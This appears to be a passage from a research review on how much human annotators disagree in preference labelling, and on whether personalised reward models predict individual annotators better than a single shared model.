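Agreement varies with the task. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students compared pairs of answers to 300 Chinese prompts and agreed with one another almost 80% of the time. Model judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. High agreement between models may reflect shared biases, so it doesn't make their labels more representative of people.

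Agreement was lower in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), where five people labelled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on about 25% of items, and the average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.33. These labels appear to be ratings rather than pairwise choices, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for the Chinese prompts. On a two-way version of the task, a model judge scored 0.93 when all five people agreed but 0.755 when no label had a majority. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward models' scores also tracked average human scores less well on the most disputed answers.

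Published datasets can understate disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five labels per comparison and removed comparisons whose three closest labels differed by more than two points, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something. Because the rule considers only the three closest labels, a comparison could stay in the dataset even if two of its five annotators strongly preferred the other answer.

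Some disagreement arises because people are inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person chose their usual favourite with the same probability q each time, and never declared a tie, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, so q = 0.8. Two people with identical tastes would therefore also agree only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it shows that disagreement between annotators isn't always evidence of different values.

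### Reward models for individual annotators

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a game to show how much knowing the annotator could help. A player chooses one of two answers, and a randomly selected user accepts or rejects it. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers the first answer. A player who doesn't know the user can expect a success rate of max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. A player who knows z for that user can expect E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. If 60% of users always prefer the first answer and 40% always prefer the second, knowing the user raises the success rate from 60% to 100%. If every user has a 60% chance of preferring the first answer, the success rate is 60% whether or not the player knows the user.

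This guarantee applies only when the player knows z exactly. A real model has to estimate each person's preferences from a few inconsistent labels, and the errors can outweigh the benefit. Keeping each person's estimates close to the population's can limit these errors. *PEBS* (2026) does this for corrections to the scale of a shared reward model, and reports that a single model can have high overall accuracy while predicting individual annotators less well. Such corrections can improve predicted ratings, but they can't reverse a preference unless they reverse the scale.

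*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that current reward models performed poorly on comparisons where the better answer depended on the user. Models with no information about the user still did better than chance, probably because personal preferences partly overlap with general ones. Larger models were not always better. In one family, a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 7 billion. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlated with human ratings of personalised answers at only about 0.3. It suggests user-specific models as future work.

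Evidence that such models predict real people better is still mixed. *CoPL* (2025) compares personalised reward models with a single Bradley–Terry model, but its users belong to artificial groups built from scores for different qualities of an answer. Success on these groups shows that a method can recover differences deliberately put into the data. On real comparisons of chatbot answers, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from personal deviations. Inconsistent choices also limit how much any personal model can gain. If people choose their usual favourite 80% of the time, even a perfect model of each person would predict only 80% of their labels correctly.
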